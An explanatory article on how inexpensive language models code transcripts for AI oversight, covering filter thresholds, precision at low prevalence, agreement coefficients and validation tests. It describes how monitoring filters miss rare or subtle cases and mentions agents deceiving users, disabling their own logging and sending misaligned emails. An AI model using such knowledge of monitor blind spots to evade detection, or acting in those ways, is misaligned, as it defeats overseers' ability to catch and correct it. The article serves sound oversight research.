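# How far cheap language models can be trusted to code material for AI oversight

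## What do cheap language-model coders do in oversight?

In the social sciences, coding means sorting texts into categories by written rules. For example, a researcher who wants to know how often newspapers blame immigrants for crime might have assistants read a few thousand articles and note whether each one does. Social scientists call this content analysis. For most of its history, researchers could code only as much text as they could find patient people to read. Since about 2023, they have given more and more of the reading to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

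People who oversee AI systems also have too few readers. They want to know whether a chatbot helped someone plan a crime, or whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) deceived the person it worked for. The evidence is in transcripts, the logs of what users and models wrote and what the models did. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran tens of millions of transcripts from its internal coding agents through an automated monitor in five months, and that about 1,000 set off alerts that went to staff for review. OpenAI used a strong model as its monitor, but overseers with less money or more text have an inexpensive model read the transcripts first.

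### Units, codebooks and coders

Every coding project has to choose its unit, the piece of text that gets one label, such as a social-media post, one turn of a conversation, an email or a whole transcript. It also needs a codebook, the written rules and examples that define the categories. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) reprints one by the researcher Gabrielle Martins van Jaarsveld for grading how specific a student's weekly study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" gets a 0. A goal of reading all the materials for Friday's tutorial gets a 1, because "all the materials" is still vague. To get a 2, the student has to name something as specific as the five articles assigned on the course website. The rules are this detailed because two strangers using the same codebook should give the same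 text the same label.

Researchers check this by having two or more people code the same texts independently and measuring how far they agree beyond chance, usually with Krippendorff's alpha. They then compare any cheaper coder against trusted labels, which come from the best procedure available, such as trained coders working this way. Fang and colleagues advise keeping the texts with trusted labels out of the examples in a model's instructions, because including the answers would make the model look better than it is.

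When a language model does the coding, the codebook becomes the core of the prompt, the instructions that accompany each text. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) defines the coder as a specific model version together with a prompt and the sampling settings, which govern how much chance enters the output. Changing any of these changes the coder, even if the model's brand name stays the same. Human coders remember earlier texts, so their reading of a category tends to drift over a long project. A model handles each request afresh, which removes that kind of drift, but it also means losing the human assistant who points out a gap in the codebook after coding many texts.

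Price pushes codebooks to be short. A codebook for people can run to many pages, and Haman deliberately kept the model's version so brief that prompt and post together came to about 295 tokens. (A token is the unit in which models process text and companies charge for it, roughly three quarters of an English word.)

### Filtering, scoring and counting

Filtering is the job that most directly replaces a reader. The filter is the first stage of an oversight pipeline and decides what later stages will see. It sends whatever it flags to a reviewer, either a stronger model or a person, who judges it properly. It discards the rest, and normally nobody looks at that material again.

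In November 2026, the company Reflection released a filter of this kind, described in *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026). The filter gives every user request and assistant response 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and flags the item if any score reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 0.5, and each team can change it. Lowering it catches more violations but also sends reviewers more harmless conversations. Ovalle and colleagues recommend that teams set the threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations, because the rate of false alarms in real traffic may differ from the rate on a test set.

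Some filters are much smaller than this. An activation probe is a tiny classifier that reads a model's internal state instead of its text. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions that OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers of this type alongside automated investigators. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, which combines logistic classifiers (simple statistical models that turn a weighted sum of numbers into a probability) with reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating.

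Scoring is used mostly in testing, where a safety test can produce thousands of answers that need grading. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade answers from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (overtly harmful). In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used a scale from 0 to 7 for the severity of each problem that AI judges found in ChatGPT conversations. Those judges were strong reasoning models, but a cheaper model would do the same task. A score becomes a yes/no label when someone decides to act on everything above, say, 3.

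The same labels can also be counted to estimate how often something happens. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports on AI agents that ran competing businesses in a simulation and wrote each other 2,583 emails. A model judge labelled 12.58% of the emails misaligned, with a 95% interval from 8.88% to 16.61%. The same labels give a much higher rate when the unit is larger than an email. The judge found at least one misaligned email in 59 of the 79 instances of one model running one business (about 75%), and in all 20 simulated competitions (100%).

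Researchers also use counts to compare models. *Propensity Inference* (2026) counts the transcripts that show unsanctioned behaviour for each model and test environment. It reports 532 of 8,307 transcripts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 2,947 of 33,217 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels record what a model did but not its motive, and *Propensity Inference* notes that some of the counted cases may come from a model's confusion about the task.

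### What "cheap" means

Haman set the limit for a cheap model at $0.15 per million input tokens, counting discounted batch rates, under which a company processes requests in bulk and returns the results later. Prices change quickly, but in November 2026 the low-priced tiers of two large model families were below that limit. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Haiku 5.5, sold for classification and other high-volume tasks, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model for demanding reasoning, costs $8 and $40. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, and GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. In May 2026, Google charged $0.25 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which meets Haman's limit only at the half-price batch rate.

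Coding short texts with a cheap model costs very little. Coding 50,000 posts with any of the ten models that agreed best with Haman's reference labels cost between $1.18 and $5.10 at September 2025 prices. At 295 input tokens and 5 output tokens per post, the same job would cost about $1.60 with Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna and about $128 with Fable 5.2. It would cost about $458 with the original GPT-4, which OpenAI's *Pricing* page still listed in September 2026 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens.

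Transcripts are longer than posts, so the difference in cost starts to limit what an overseer can do. The table gives the input cost of coding one million transcripts at Anthropic's standard prices, using the company's examples of document length.

| Length of each transcript | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2,500 tokens (an average web page) | $250 | $20,000 |
| 25,000 tokens (a large documentation page) | $2,500 | $200,000 |
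| 125,000 tokens (a research paper) | $62,500 | $1,000,000 |

The gap narrows from 80-fold to 16-fold in the last row because Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. This matters especially for oversight because an agent that works for hours can leave a very long log. Batch processing halves every figure in the table. If the coder writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each label, a million transcripts cost an additional $250 with Haiku and $20,000 with Fable.

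A team that runs its own small classifier pays for hardware instead of tokens. Iris Content Guard has 28.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), uses 3.2 billion of them for each token, and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. Its categories are fixed during training, so it needs no codebook in the prompt, and it produces scores without writing any text. But a team that wants to change the codebook has to retrain the classifier, while a prompted model needs only an edit to its instructions.

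### The four outcomes of a yes/no label

Suppose an overseer has 1,000,000 transcripts, and 1,000 of them contain the behaviour that the codebook describes. These 1,000 are the true cases, and their share of all the transcripts, 0.1%, is the prevalence. This example assumes a prevalence, but in practice nobody knows it in advance.

A yes/no label can turn out in four ways. The coder flags a true case (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative). It flags a harmless transcript (a false positive, or false alarm) or rightly leaves it alone (a true negative). Two rates describe how the coder behaves:

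- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the coder flags. Computer scientists call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of harmless items that the coder leaves unflagged.

Suppose the filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Both numbers are illustrative, but Ovalle and colleagues also compare classifiers at a specificity of at least 95%, meaning that each flags at most 5% of safe items. With these numbers, the million transcripts divide as follows.

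| | True cases | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Discarded | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases. Here it is 900 out of 50,850, or about 1.8%. A reviewer therefore reads about 56 transcripts for every true case. At five minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts takes more than 4,200 hours, or over two years of full-time work. The filter still removes 95% of the reading, but it also discards 100 true cases, which make up about one in 9,500 of the discarded transcripts.

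It may seem odd that a coder with 90% and 95% to its name is wrong 98 times out of 100 when it raises a flag. The reason is that harmless transcripts outnumber true cases by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless side swamps a high success rate on the other:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Higher sensitivity would hardly improve precision. With specificity still at 95%, a filter that caught all 1,000 true cases would have a precision of 2.0%. Raising specificity to 99.5%, with sensitivity still at 90%, would increase precision to about 15%.

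Prevalence affects precision just as strongly, and test sets often hide this. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) presents 14 yes/no classifiers, each for a different behaviour in people's conversations with AI companions, and evaluates them on sets with one positive example for every four negatives. On such a set, the filter from the running example would have a precision of 82% without any change to the filter itself. The paper warns against taking its precision figures as estimates for the full body of conversations, where the behaviours are much rarer.

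Precision alone can also make a coder look better than it is. A coder that flags only the ten most blatant cases in the million, all correctly, has a precision of 100% but a sensitivity of 1%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, therefore recommends interpreting precision together with recall, another name for sensitivity. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a worse measure than either when the behaviour is rare. The filter in the running example has an accuracy of 95.0%, while a coder that never flags anything scores 99.9%.

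### Catching cases and estimating rates

In his slides *Content Analysis*, the political scientist Gary King uses spam to illustrate two things people want from labels: judging each email and estimating what proportion of email is spam. Counting the emails a filter labels as spam gives the right proportion if the filter is perfect. In *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Hopkins and King (2010) observe that computer scientists had tuned most of their methods to classify individual documents, while social scientists usually wanted the proportion.

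Oversight requires both finding individual cases, such as a transcript in which an agent disabled its own logging, and measuring whether a new model does this more often than the old one. The filter in the running example finds cases fairly well, catching 900 of 1,000. But its flag rate can't be taken at face value as a measure of how often the behavior occurs, because it flags 5.1% of transcripts, about fifty times the true rate of 0.1%.

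A different coder might miss 500 of the 1,000 true cases and wrongly flag 500 harmless transcripts. The two kinds of error cancel, so its count of 1,000 is exactly right, but as a filter it loses half of the cases the overseer is looking for. If it improved to miss only 100 true cases but still raised 500 false alarms, it would make 600 mistakes instead of 1,000, yet its count would rise to 1,400, which is 40% too high. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warn that a method that labels more documents correctly can give a more biased proportion.

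A filter needs high sensitivity, and enough specificity that the reviewers can keep up. The cases it misses can't be recovered, because an overseer can calculate that there are about 100 true cases among 949,150 discarded transcripts, but not which ones they are.

A coder can get many individual texts wrong and still be useful for estimating a rate, provided someone knows how often it errs in each direction. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, adjusts the observed rate for the judge's known error rates. It is hard to know these error rates precisely enough. If the filter in the running example wrongly flagged 5.1% of harmless transcripts and the overseer believed the figure was 5.0%, there would be 999 more false alarms than expected, about as many as there are true cases. Comparing two models also requires the coder to err equally often on both models' transcripts.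 Otherwise, a difference in the coder's errors can look like a difference between the models.

One advantage of counting is that it doesn't require coding every transcript. An overseer who only wants a rate can give a random sample to a strong model or to trained people, and may not need a cheap coder at all. A filter has to cover every transcript, because any it skipped might be one the overseer needed to see.

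## What does agreement between coders prove?

Outside the running example, overseers don't know which transcripts are true cases. They have the cheap model's labels, perhaps a few hundred labels from people or a stronger model, and a figure for how often the two sets of labels match. That figure alone doesn't prove that the cheap model works as a coder. What it proves depends on who the coders were and how common the category was in the sample, and it doesn't show why the coders chose the same label.

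### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders read ten transcripts and decide whether the agent misled its user.

| Transcript | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Second coder | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

Percent agreement is the share of transcripts to which both coders gave the same label, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Two coders who guessed without reading the transcripts would also agree on some of them, so researchers usually report a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement.

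Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement that would arise if each coder handed out labels at random in their usual proportions:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Each coder said yes to four transcripts out of ten. By chance they would both say yes 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both say no 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.52. Kappa is therefore 0.28 / 0.48, or 0.58.

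Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, give the formula as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement that chance would produce. For the ten transcripts, the calculation goes like this:

1. The coders differ on 2 of 10 transcripts, so D_o = 0.20.
2. Together they gave 20 labels, 8 yes and 12 no.
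3. Two labels drawn at random from these 20 differ with probability 2 × (8 × 12) / (20 × 19) = 0.505, which is D_e.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.505 = 0.60.

Kappa and alpha are usually close when both coders use the labels at similar rates. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that kappa suits only two fixed coders who both label every text, while alpha allows any number of coders, missing labels and ordered scales. With alpha, a disagreement between 6 and 7 on a severity scale from 0 to 7 can count less than one between 1 and 7.

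Now suppose that both coders say no to eight transcripts and each flags a different one of the remaining two. They still agree on 80%, but only 2 of the 20 labels are now yes, so D_e falls to 0.189 and alpha is −0.06. That seems right, since they never flagged the same transcript.

### How much agreement is enough?

Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. An alpha of 0.80 can be pictured as the agreement coders would reach if they labelled 80% of the texts identically and the other 20% at random. These cut-offs are conventions for ordinary research, with no theorem behind them. Krippendorff tied the standard to how serious a wrong conclusion would be, so riskier uses call for stricter ones.

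Caban, of the software company Red Hat, applies this idea to tests of AI agents and proposes cut-offs of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. Caban also rejects the older Landis–Koch scale, which labels any kappa above 0.61 "substantial", because it was designed for human raters in behavioural science. But the proposed cut-offs are too close together for most samples to distinguish. With 100 texts split evenly between yes and no, an alpha of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.84, which contains all three.

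Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, and 26 of them report no chance-corrected agreement, so they have no such figure to compare with a cut-off. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

A bad codebook can also pass a fixed threshold more easily than a good one. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) note in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that counting a keyword is trivial to replicate but usually misses part of the concept. An overseer who replaced "the agent deceived the user" with "the transcript contains the word *lie*" would get an alpha of 1 but learn very little about deception.

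For some safety categories, even agreement between people falls far short of an alpha of 0.667. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, calculated human agreement on 20 datasets. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, alpha was 0.20. Omar and colleagues treat 0.2 as the minimum at which labels carry a shared signal worth preserving. That can be enough for an average over many raters, but one rater's label is a poor basis for declaring a conversation unsafe.

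### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Krippendorff distinguished three kinds of reliability. Stability means that the same coder gives the same texts the same labels a second time. Reproducibility means that different coders, working independently from the same codebook, give the same labels. Accuracy means that the labels match a standard there is good reason to trust.

If a model gives the same label each time it codes the same transcript, that shows only that its coding is stable. Most models give nearly the same label every time when the randomness of their output is set to zero. A program that flags every transcript containing the word "sorry" is also perfectly stable, so stability doesn't show that the labels are correct. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) points out that repeated calls to one model share the same training, so their agreement can't replace independent validation.

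Headline results can easily obscure the difference between stability and reproducibility. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) cites a finding that GPT, given tweets and a two-sentence prompt, agreed with itself across runs more than trained coders agreed with one another. This compares the model's stability with the humans' reproducibility. To compare stability for both, the same people would have to code the same tweets twice.

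Agreement between coders shows that the coding is reproducible only if they worked independently, and overseers can't assume that even of human coders. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers used language models for their tasks, so two workers who agree may both have pasted the text into the same chatbot.

An overseer ultimately wants a filter to be accurate, and a chance-corrected coefficient is the wrong way to measure that. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa and alpha measure how consistently two annotators label items, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the true labels are known. Trusted labels only approximate the truth, though. Caban writes that a high kappa against a human reference shows that a grader is consistent with that reference, not that it is right in an absolute sense.

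### When true cases are rare

Measured against the truth, the filter in the running example gives the right label to 95% of the million transcripts, yet its kappa is about 0.03. The filter flags 5.085% of transcripts and the true share is 0.1%, so random labels in those proportions would already agree almost 95% of the time:

p_e = 0.05085 × 0.001 + 0.94915 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9483

κ = (0.9500 − 0.9483) / (1 − 0.9483) ≈ 0.03

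When half the transcripts in the test set are true cases, the same filter is right slightly less often, 92.5% of the time. But chance agreement falls to 0.50, and kappa is 0.85. The table shows results for the proportions of true cases in between, all at a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
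|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 94.8% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The same filter may therefore have a kappa of 0.85 when a developer tests it on a balanced set and 0.03 when an auditor checks it in live traffic. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) similarly finds that kappa and accuracy change with prevalence even when sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%.

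Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but a low kappa on rare behaviour can also reflect real errors. *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026), a study that maps wheat fields from satellite images, attributes its low kappa partly to skewed categories and partly to land that the classifier got wrong. The filter's low kappa likewise partly reflects its many false alarms. But the filter also makes true cases about 18 times as common in the reviewer's pile as they were in the traffic, which is the reason for having it, and its kappa of 0.03 does not show this.

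Gwet's AC1 is the best-known remedy. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement, p_e, differently. For yes/no labels, p_e is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes labels across the two coders. When nearly every label is no, this is close to 0, whereas kappa's p_e is close to 1. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes AC1 as more stable when categories are imbalanced. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses it because nearly all decisions in some literature reviews are the same, so a few mistakes would sharply lower kappa.

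AC1 conceals the worst failure an oversight filter can have, which is never flagging anything. In live traffic, a coder that does this scores 0.999 on AC1, higher than the filter's 0.947, while kappa gives it a 0. A similar problem may affect *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), in which two people checked the output of a pipeline that collects AI harms from social-media comments. In subsets where one of them gave every item the same label, kappa fell to 0.000 while AC1 and percent agreement stayed high. The paper interprets this as strong reliability. That may be right, but someone who never used the other label hasn't shown that they would recognise an item that deserved it.

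It is better to report sensitivity and specificity as two separate figures. *Balanced Accuracy* recommends a single score that averages them, which is equivalent to Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). J has the advantage of being 0.85 for the filter at every prevalence in the table. But it would also be 0.85 for a filter with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, which would miss 50 true cases instead of 100 and send reviewers 100,850 transcripts instead of 50,850. An overseer would want to know which filter they had. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* similarly lists wrongly excluded studies separately, because two models with similar F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) can differ a lot in how many relevant studies they miss.

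These two rates carry over from a test set to live traffic only if the cases are equally hard in both. *Performance metrics in machine learning* notes that its curves don't describe a classifier whose behaviour changes with the mix of cases. A filter that catches 90% of the blatant deceptions in a test set may catch far fewer subtle ones.

### Correct codes for the wrong reasons

A coder can have excellent sensitivity and specificity on a test set without measuring the intended category. Suppose a model meant to flag deception actually flags transcripts in which the agent apologises. If most of the deceptive agents in the test set apologised when caught, the model's labels will closely match the trusted labels, but in real traffic it will miss the deceptions that nobody caught.

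Pita calls this a shortcut and argues that agreement can't be used to distinguish it from real measurement. In the clearest demonstration Pita cites, which uses a simpler task, McCoy and colleagues trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on pairs where the obvious clue, shared words, pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for expert annotators.

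People and models can also rely on the same misleading clue. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates, then compared the judgments with whether the couples had exchanged contact details. The model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. This is one study, and it concerns prediction more than coding, as Pita acknowledges. Still, a researcher who had only the human ratings would have mistaken some of that shared error for evidence that the model's scores were valid.

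Pita also worries that the wording of the prompt changes what the model measures. In one test, a model coded a fixed set of texts for respect for authority, one of the moral categories psychologists use. It found this category 96% more often than humans did, but 38% less often than humans once the prompt included worked examples. A validation result for one prompt therefore may not hold for another.

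Pita's proposed solution, grain calibration, divides a category into simple yes/no questions. To code a text for moral concern about harm, the model would answer whether the text mentions suffering, whether the welfare of a feeling creature is at stake, and whether the writer takes a moral stance on it, quoting the words that support each answer. A simple statistical rule, fitted to human codes, then combines the answers. If the rule puts nearly all the weight on whether the text mentions suffering, the model is reacting to vocabulary, and the researcher revises the questions.

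Pita only proposes this and leaves the demonstration to a later paper. The model could still use a shortcut to answer each small question, and fitting the rule to human codes reintroduces human mistakes. To address these problems, Pita proposes making the questions simple enough to answer from the text alone and comparing the weights with the theory behind the category. Even if that falls short, a quoted passage gives a reviewer something to check that a label alone would not.

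### Model error or an ambiguous task?

When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the codebook may allow both labels. Nakamura and colleagues tried to find out how much disagreement arises because the codebook allows both. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and coded them using the same codebooks they gave to crowd workers and 13 models. The models also disagreed on the texts that the three authors disagreed on, and clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement both among people and between people and models.

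This is good evidence that unclear rules cause some of the disagreement that researchers blame on models. It doesn't show that the labels are right when all the coders agree, as the speed-dating study shows. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the codebooks, which might have made them unusually easy for models to follow, but the main findings held up in three studies with original codebooks.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, put numbers on the division. They used four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as grading the grammar of a sentence, and separated near misses (one level off) from larger errors. Two graduate students coded a small sample from the same instructions as the model. For each type of error, Xu and colleagues then attributed part of the model's error rate, m, to the task, based on the human error rate, h:

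task-driven error = m × h / (h + m)

Error that isn't driven by the task counts as the model's own. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 reduced the model's own error, while the task-driven error changed by less than 1% on each task. Xu and colleagues suggest that researchers can therefore use a trial with a small model to estimate how well any model could do, before paying for a better one.

Some of this stability comes from the formula itself. If people err on 20% of texts and a model on 40%, the task-driven part is 13.3 percentage points and the model's part 26.7. If a better model errs on 20%, both parts are 10. The model's part falls by 16.7 points and the task-driven part by only 3.3, whatever caused the errors. The formula also uses only overall error rates, so its result is the same whether the model and the people failed on the same texts or on different ones. Comparing disagreement text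 by text, as Nakamura and colleagues do, is a better guide to ambiguity.

### Can the model take a human coder's place?

If even good human coders disagree, perfect agreement is an unfair standard for a model. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the humans' own disagreement as the yardstick. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people code the same 50 to 100 texts, and so does the model.
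2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each text, how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. The researcher counts how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often that person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks that the model's share isn't lower by more than an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 against crowd workers, 0.15 against skilled annotators and 0.2 against experts.
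5. The researcher repeats this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test with at least one prompt. Because of the allowance, a model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Weak human coders also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the humans agreed with each other.

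The basic test is dangerous for rare behaviour because it can pass a model that never detects it. Suppose that 100 transcripts contain one true case, which all three people spot, and that the model never flags anything. The model ties with each person on 99 transcripts and loses on one. Its share is 0.01 lower than each person's, well within the allowance of 0.1, so it passes against all three. Calderon and colleagues describe an adaptation for imbalanced labels in an appendix, and anyone testing an oversight filter this way would need it.

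Omar and colleagues, including all three people who proposed the original test, have since published a version based on alpha. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that disagreement doesn't rise by more than 10%. The coder that never flags would fail the new test, because replacing one person with it in the example above would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5. The new test also works when different people have coded different texts, as is usual in crowdsourcing.

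With each model's best prompt, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts against known answers on only one dataset, a collection of images. There, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2. They also note that no test of this type can reveal a bias that the model shares with the people.

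### Validation without human labels

Hansen, an economist in the Federal Reserve System, proposes checking a model's labels without using human labels, which are expensive and sometimes wrong. The test is whether a model can work back from the label to something like the original text. Suppose a model has labelled a passage from a bank's annual report as negative. The model then writes 100 negative passages on the same topic. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close the new passages are to the original. The label counts as valid if the original is about as close to the new passages as they are to one another.

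Two preliminary checks are meant to stop the model from confirming its own mistakes. The model writes passages to fit a given label, and when it then codes those passages, it must recover that label. Passages it writes for different labels must also differ measurably in meaning.

Hansen tried this on five financial texts, including a speech and a Reddit comment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels passed for all five when the choices were positive, neutral and negative. On a five-point scale, two of the five labels failed, because the model recovered "mostly negative" from its own passages only 5–7% of the time. In another trial, the model wrongly labelled the bank report as discussing investments, and that label failed the test. Hansen also used two samples of 100 news sentences. In the sample where human annotators had agreed, 82% of labels passed and 92% matched the human ones. In the sample where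 they had not, 68% passed and 65% matched.

On the three-way scale, smaller models gave the same labels as Sonnet but failed validation more often, mostly at the preliminary checks. Validation therefore partly measures how well a model writes, and it could reject a cheap coder whose labels are good.

Wrongly accepting a label would be worse. Hansen admits that a wrong label could pass if the model's reading and writing errors cancelled out, but considers this very unlikely. It seems quite likely when the model misunderstands the category. A model that confuses deception with apology would label an apologetic transcript deceptive, write apologetic transcripts when asked for deceptive ones, and find that they match. Hansen defends the method partly by arguing that a model reads and writes with the same network, but that is also a reason to expect the same misunderstanding in both.

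Two further limits matter particularly for oversight. First, models may refuse to write the material that a filter is supposed to catch, such as hate speech, which Hansen notes a model might recognise correctly but decline to produce. Second, the method works only for labels that reflect the character of the whole text. If an agent disables its logging in one line of a transcript about fixing a website, the closest matches will be other transcripts about fixing websites, whether or not the label is right.

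## How well do cheap models code ordinary text?

Research on using language models as coders expanded rapidly in 2023, when Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT sorted texts by topic, relevance, stance and framing more accurately than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Cheap models are now much better than that version of ChatGPT, and researchers compare them with experienced coders or the strongest models. The best cheap models code ordinary text such as posts, speeches and interview answers very well, but others at similar prices do badly, especially when a text isn't meant literally.

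### Sarcastic praise

Haman's benchmark, ContentBench, tested 59 low-cost models on sorting 1,000 short posts about academic papers into five categories: genuine praise, genuine criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and descriptions of standard procedure. One sarcastic post gushes over a study in which mindfulness exercises raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 models labelled it sarcastic criticism, and the other 48 labelled it genuine praise.

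GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, with instructions to make them easy for people to classify and hard for language models. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled each post separately, and Haman kept it only if all three agreed. Haman also checked all 1,000 labels for obvious mistakes. Half of the posts are spread evenly over the five categories. The other half, the "hard sarcasm" set, are all sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misclassified.

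| Model | Agreement, all posts | Hard sarcasm recognised | Cost of 50,000 posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 99.8% | 100.0% | $5.10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | $5.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 98.0% | 100.0% | $1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.7% | 91.6% | $0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 53.4% | $0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5% | 25.8% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 40.5% | 4.6% | $0.98 |
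| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3% | 4.2% | $0.30 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. GPT-4o mini cost twice as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite but missed three quarters of the hard sarcasm, while Flash Lite caught all of it. Brand didn't help much either, since GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano differed in quality despite coming from the same family.

On the evenly divided half, Llama 3.2 3B agreed with the reference labels 76% of the time. That may not be good enough even for rough work, since a model that never recognised sarcasm and got everything else right would score 80%. Across all 59 models, average sensitivity on this half was 52% for sarcasm and at least 93% for each of the other categories.

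The scores near 100% are probably somewhat too high, because the right answers were set by three models' labels. If a cheap model misreads a post in the same way as all three, ContentBench counts its answer as correct unless Haman caught the mistake. The four highest-scoring models are all from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote half of the posts and helped to label them, so their similarity to it may have raised their scores. Such similarity clearly doesn't guarantee a high score, though, because GPT-5 wrote the other half and GPT-5 Nano still came near the bottom. ContentBench also leaves out borderline posts by requiring all three models to agree, but this probably mattered less, because they agreed on 500 of 518 candidates while Haman was building the evenly divided half.

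### Needs that people don't name

A second large benchmark, from *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), uses reference labels made by people. It contains 150 synthetic interview answers in which refugees describe what help they still need. Two experienced coders independently chose the primary need in each answer from nine categories, such as food, physical safety and discrimination. They agreed on 94.7% of the answers (alpha 0.938), and a lead researcher settled the rest.

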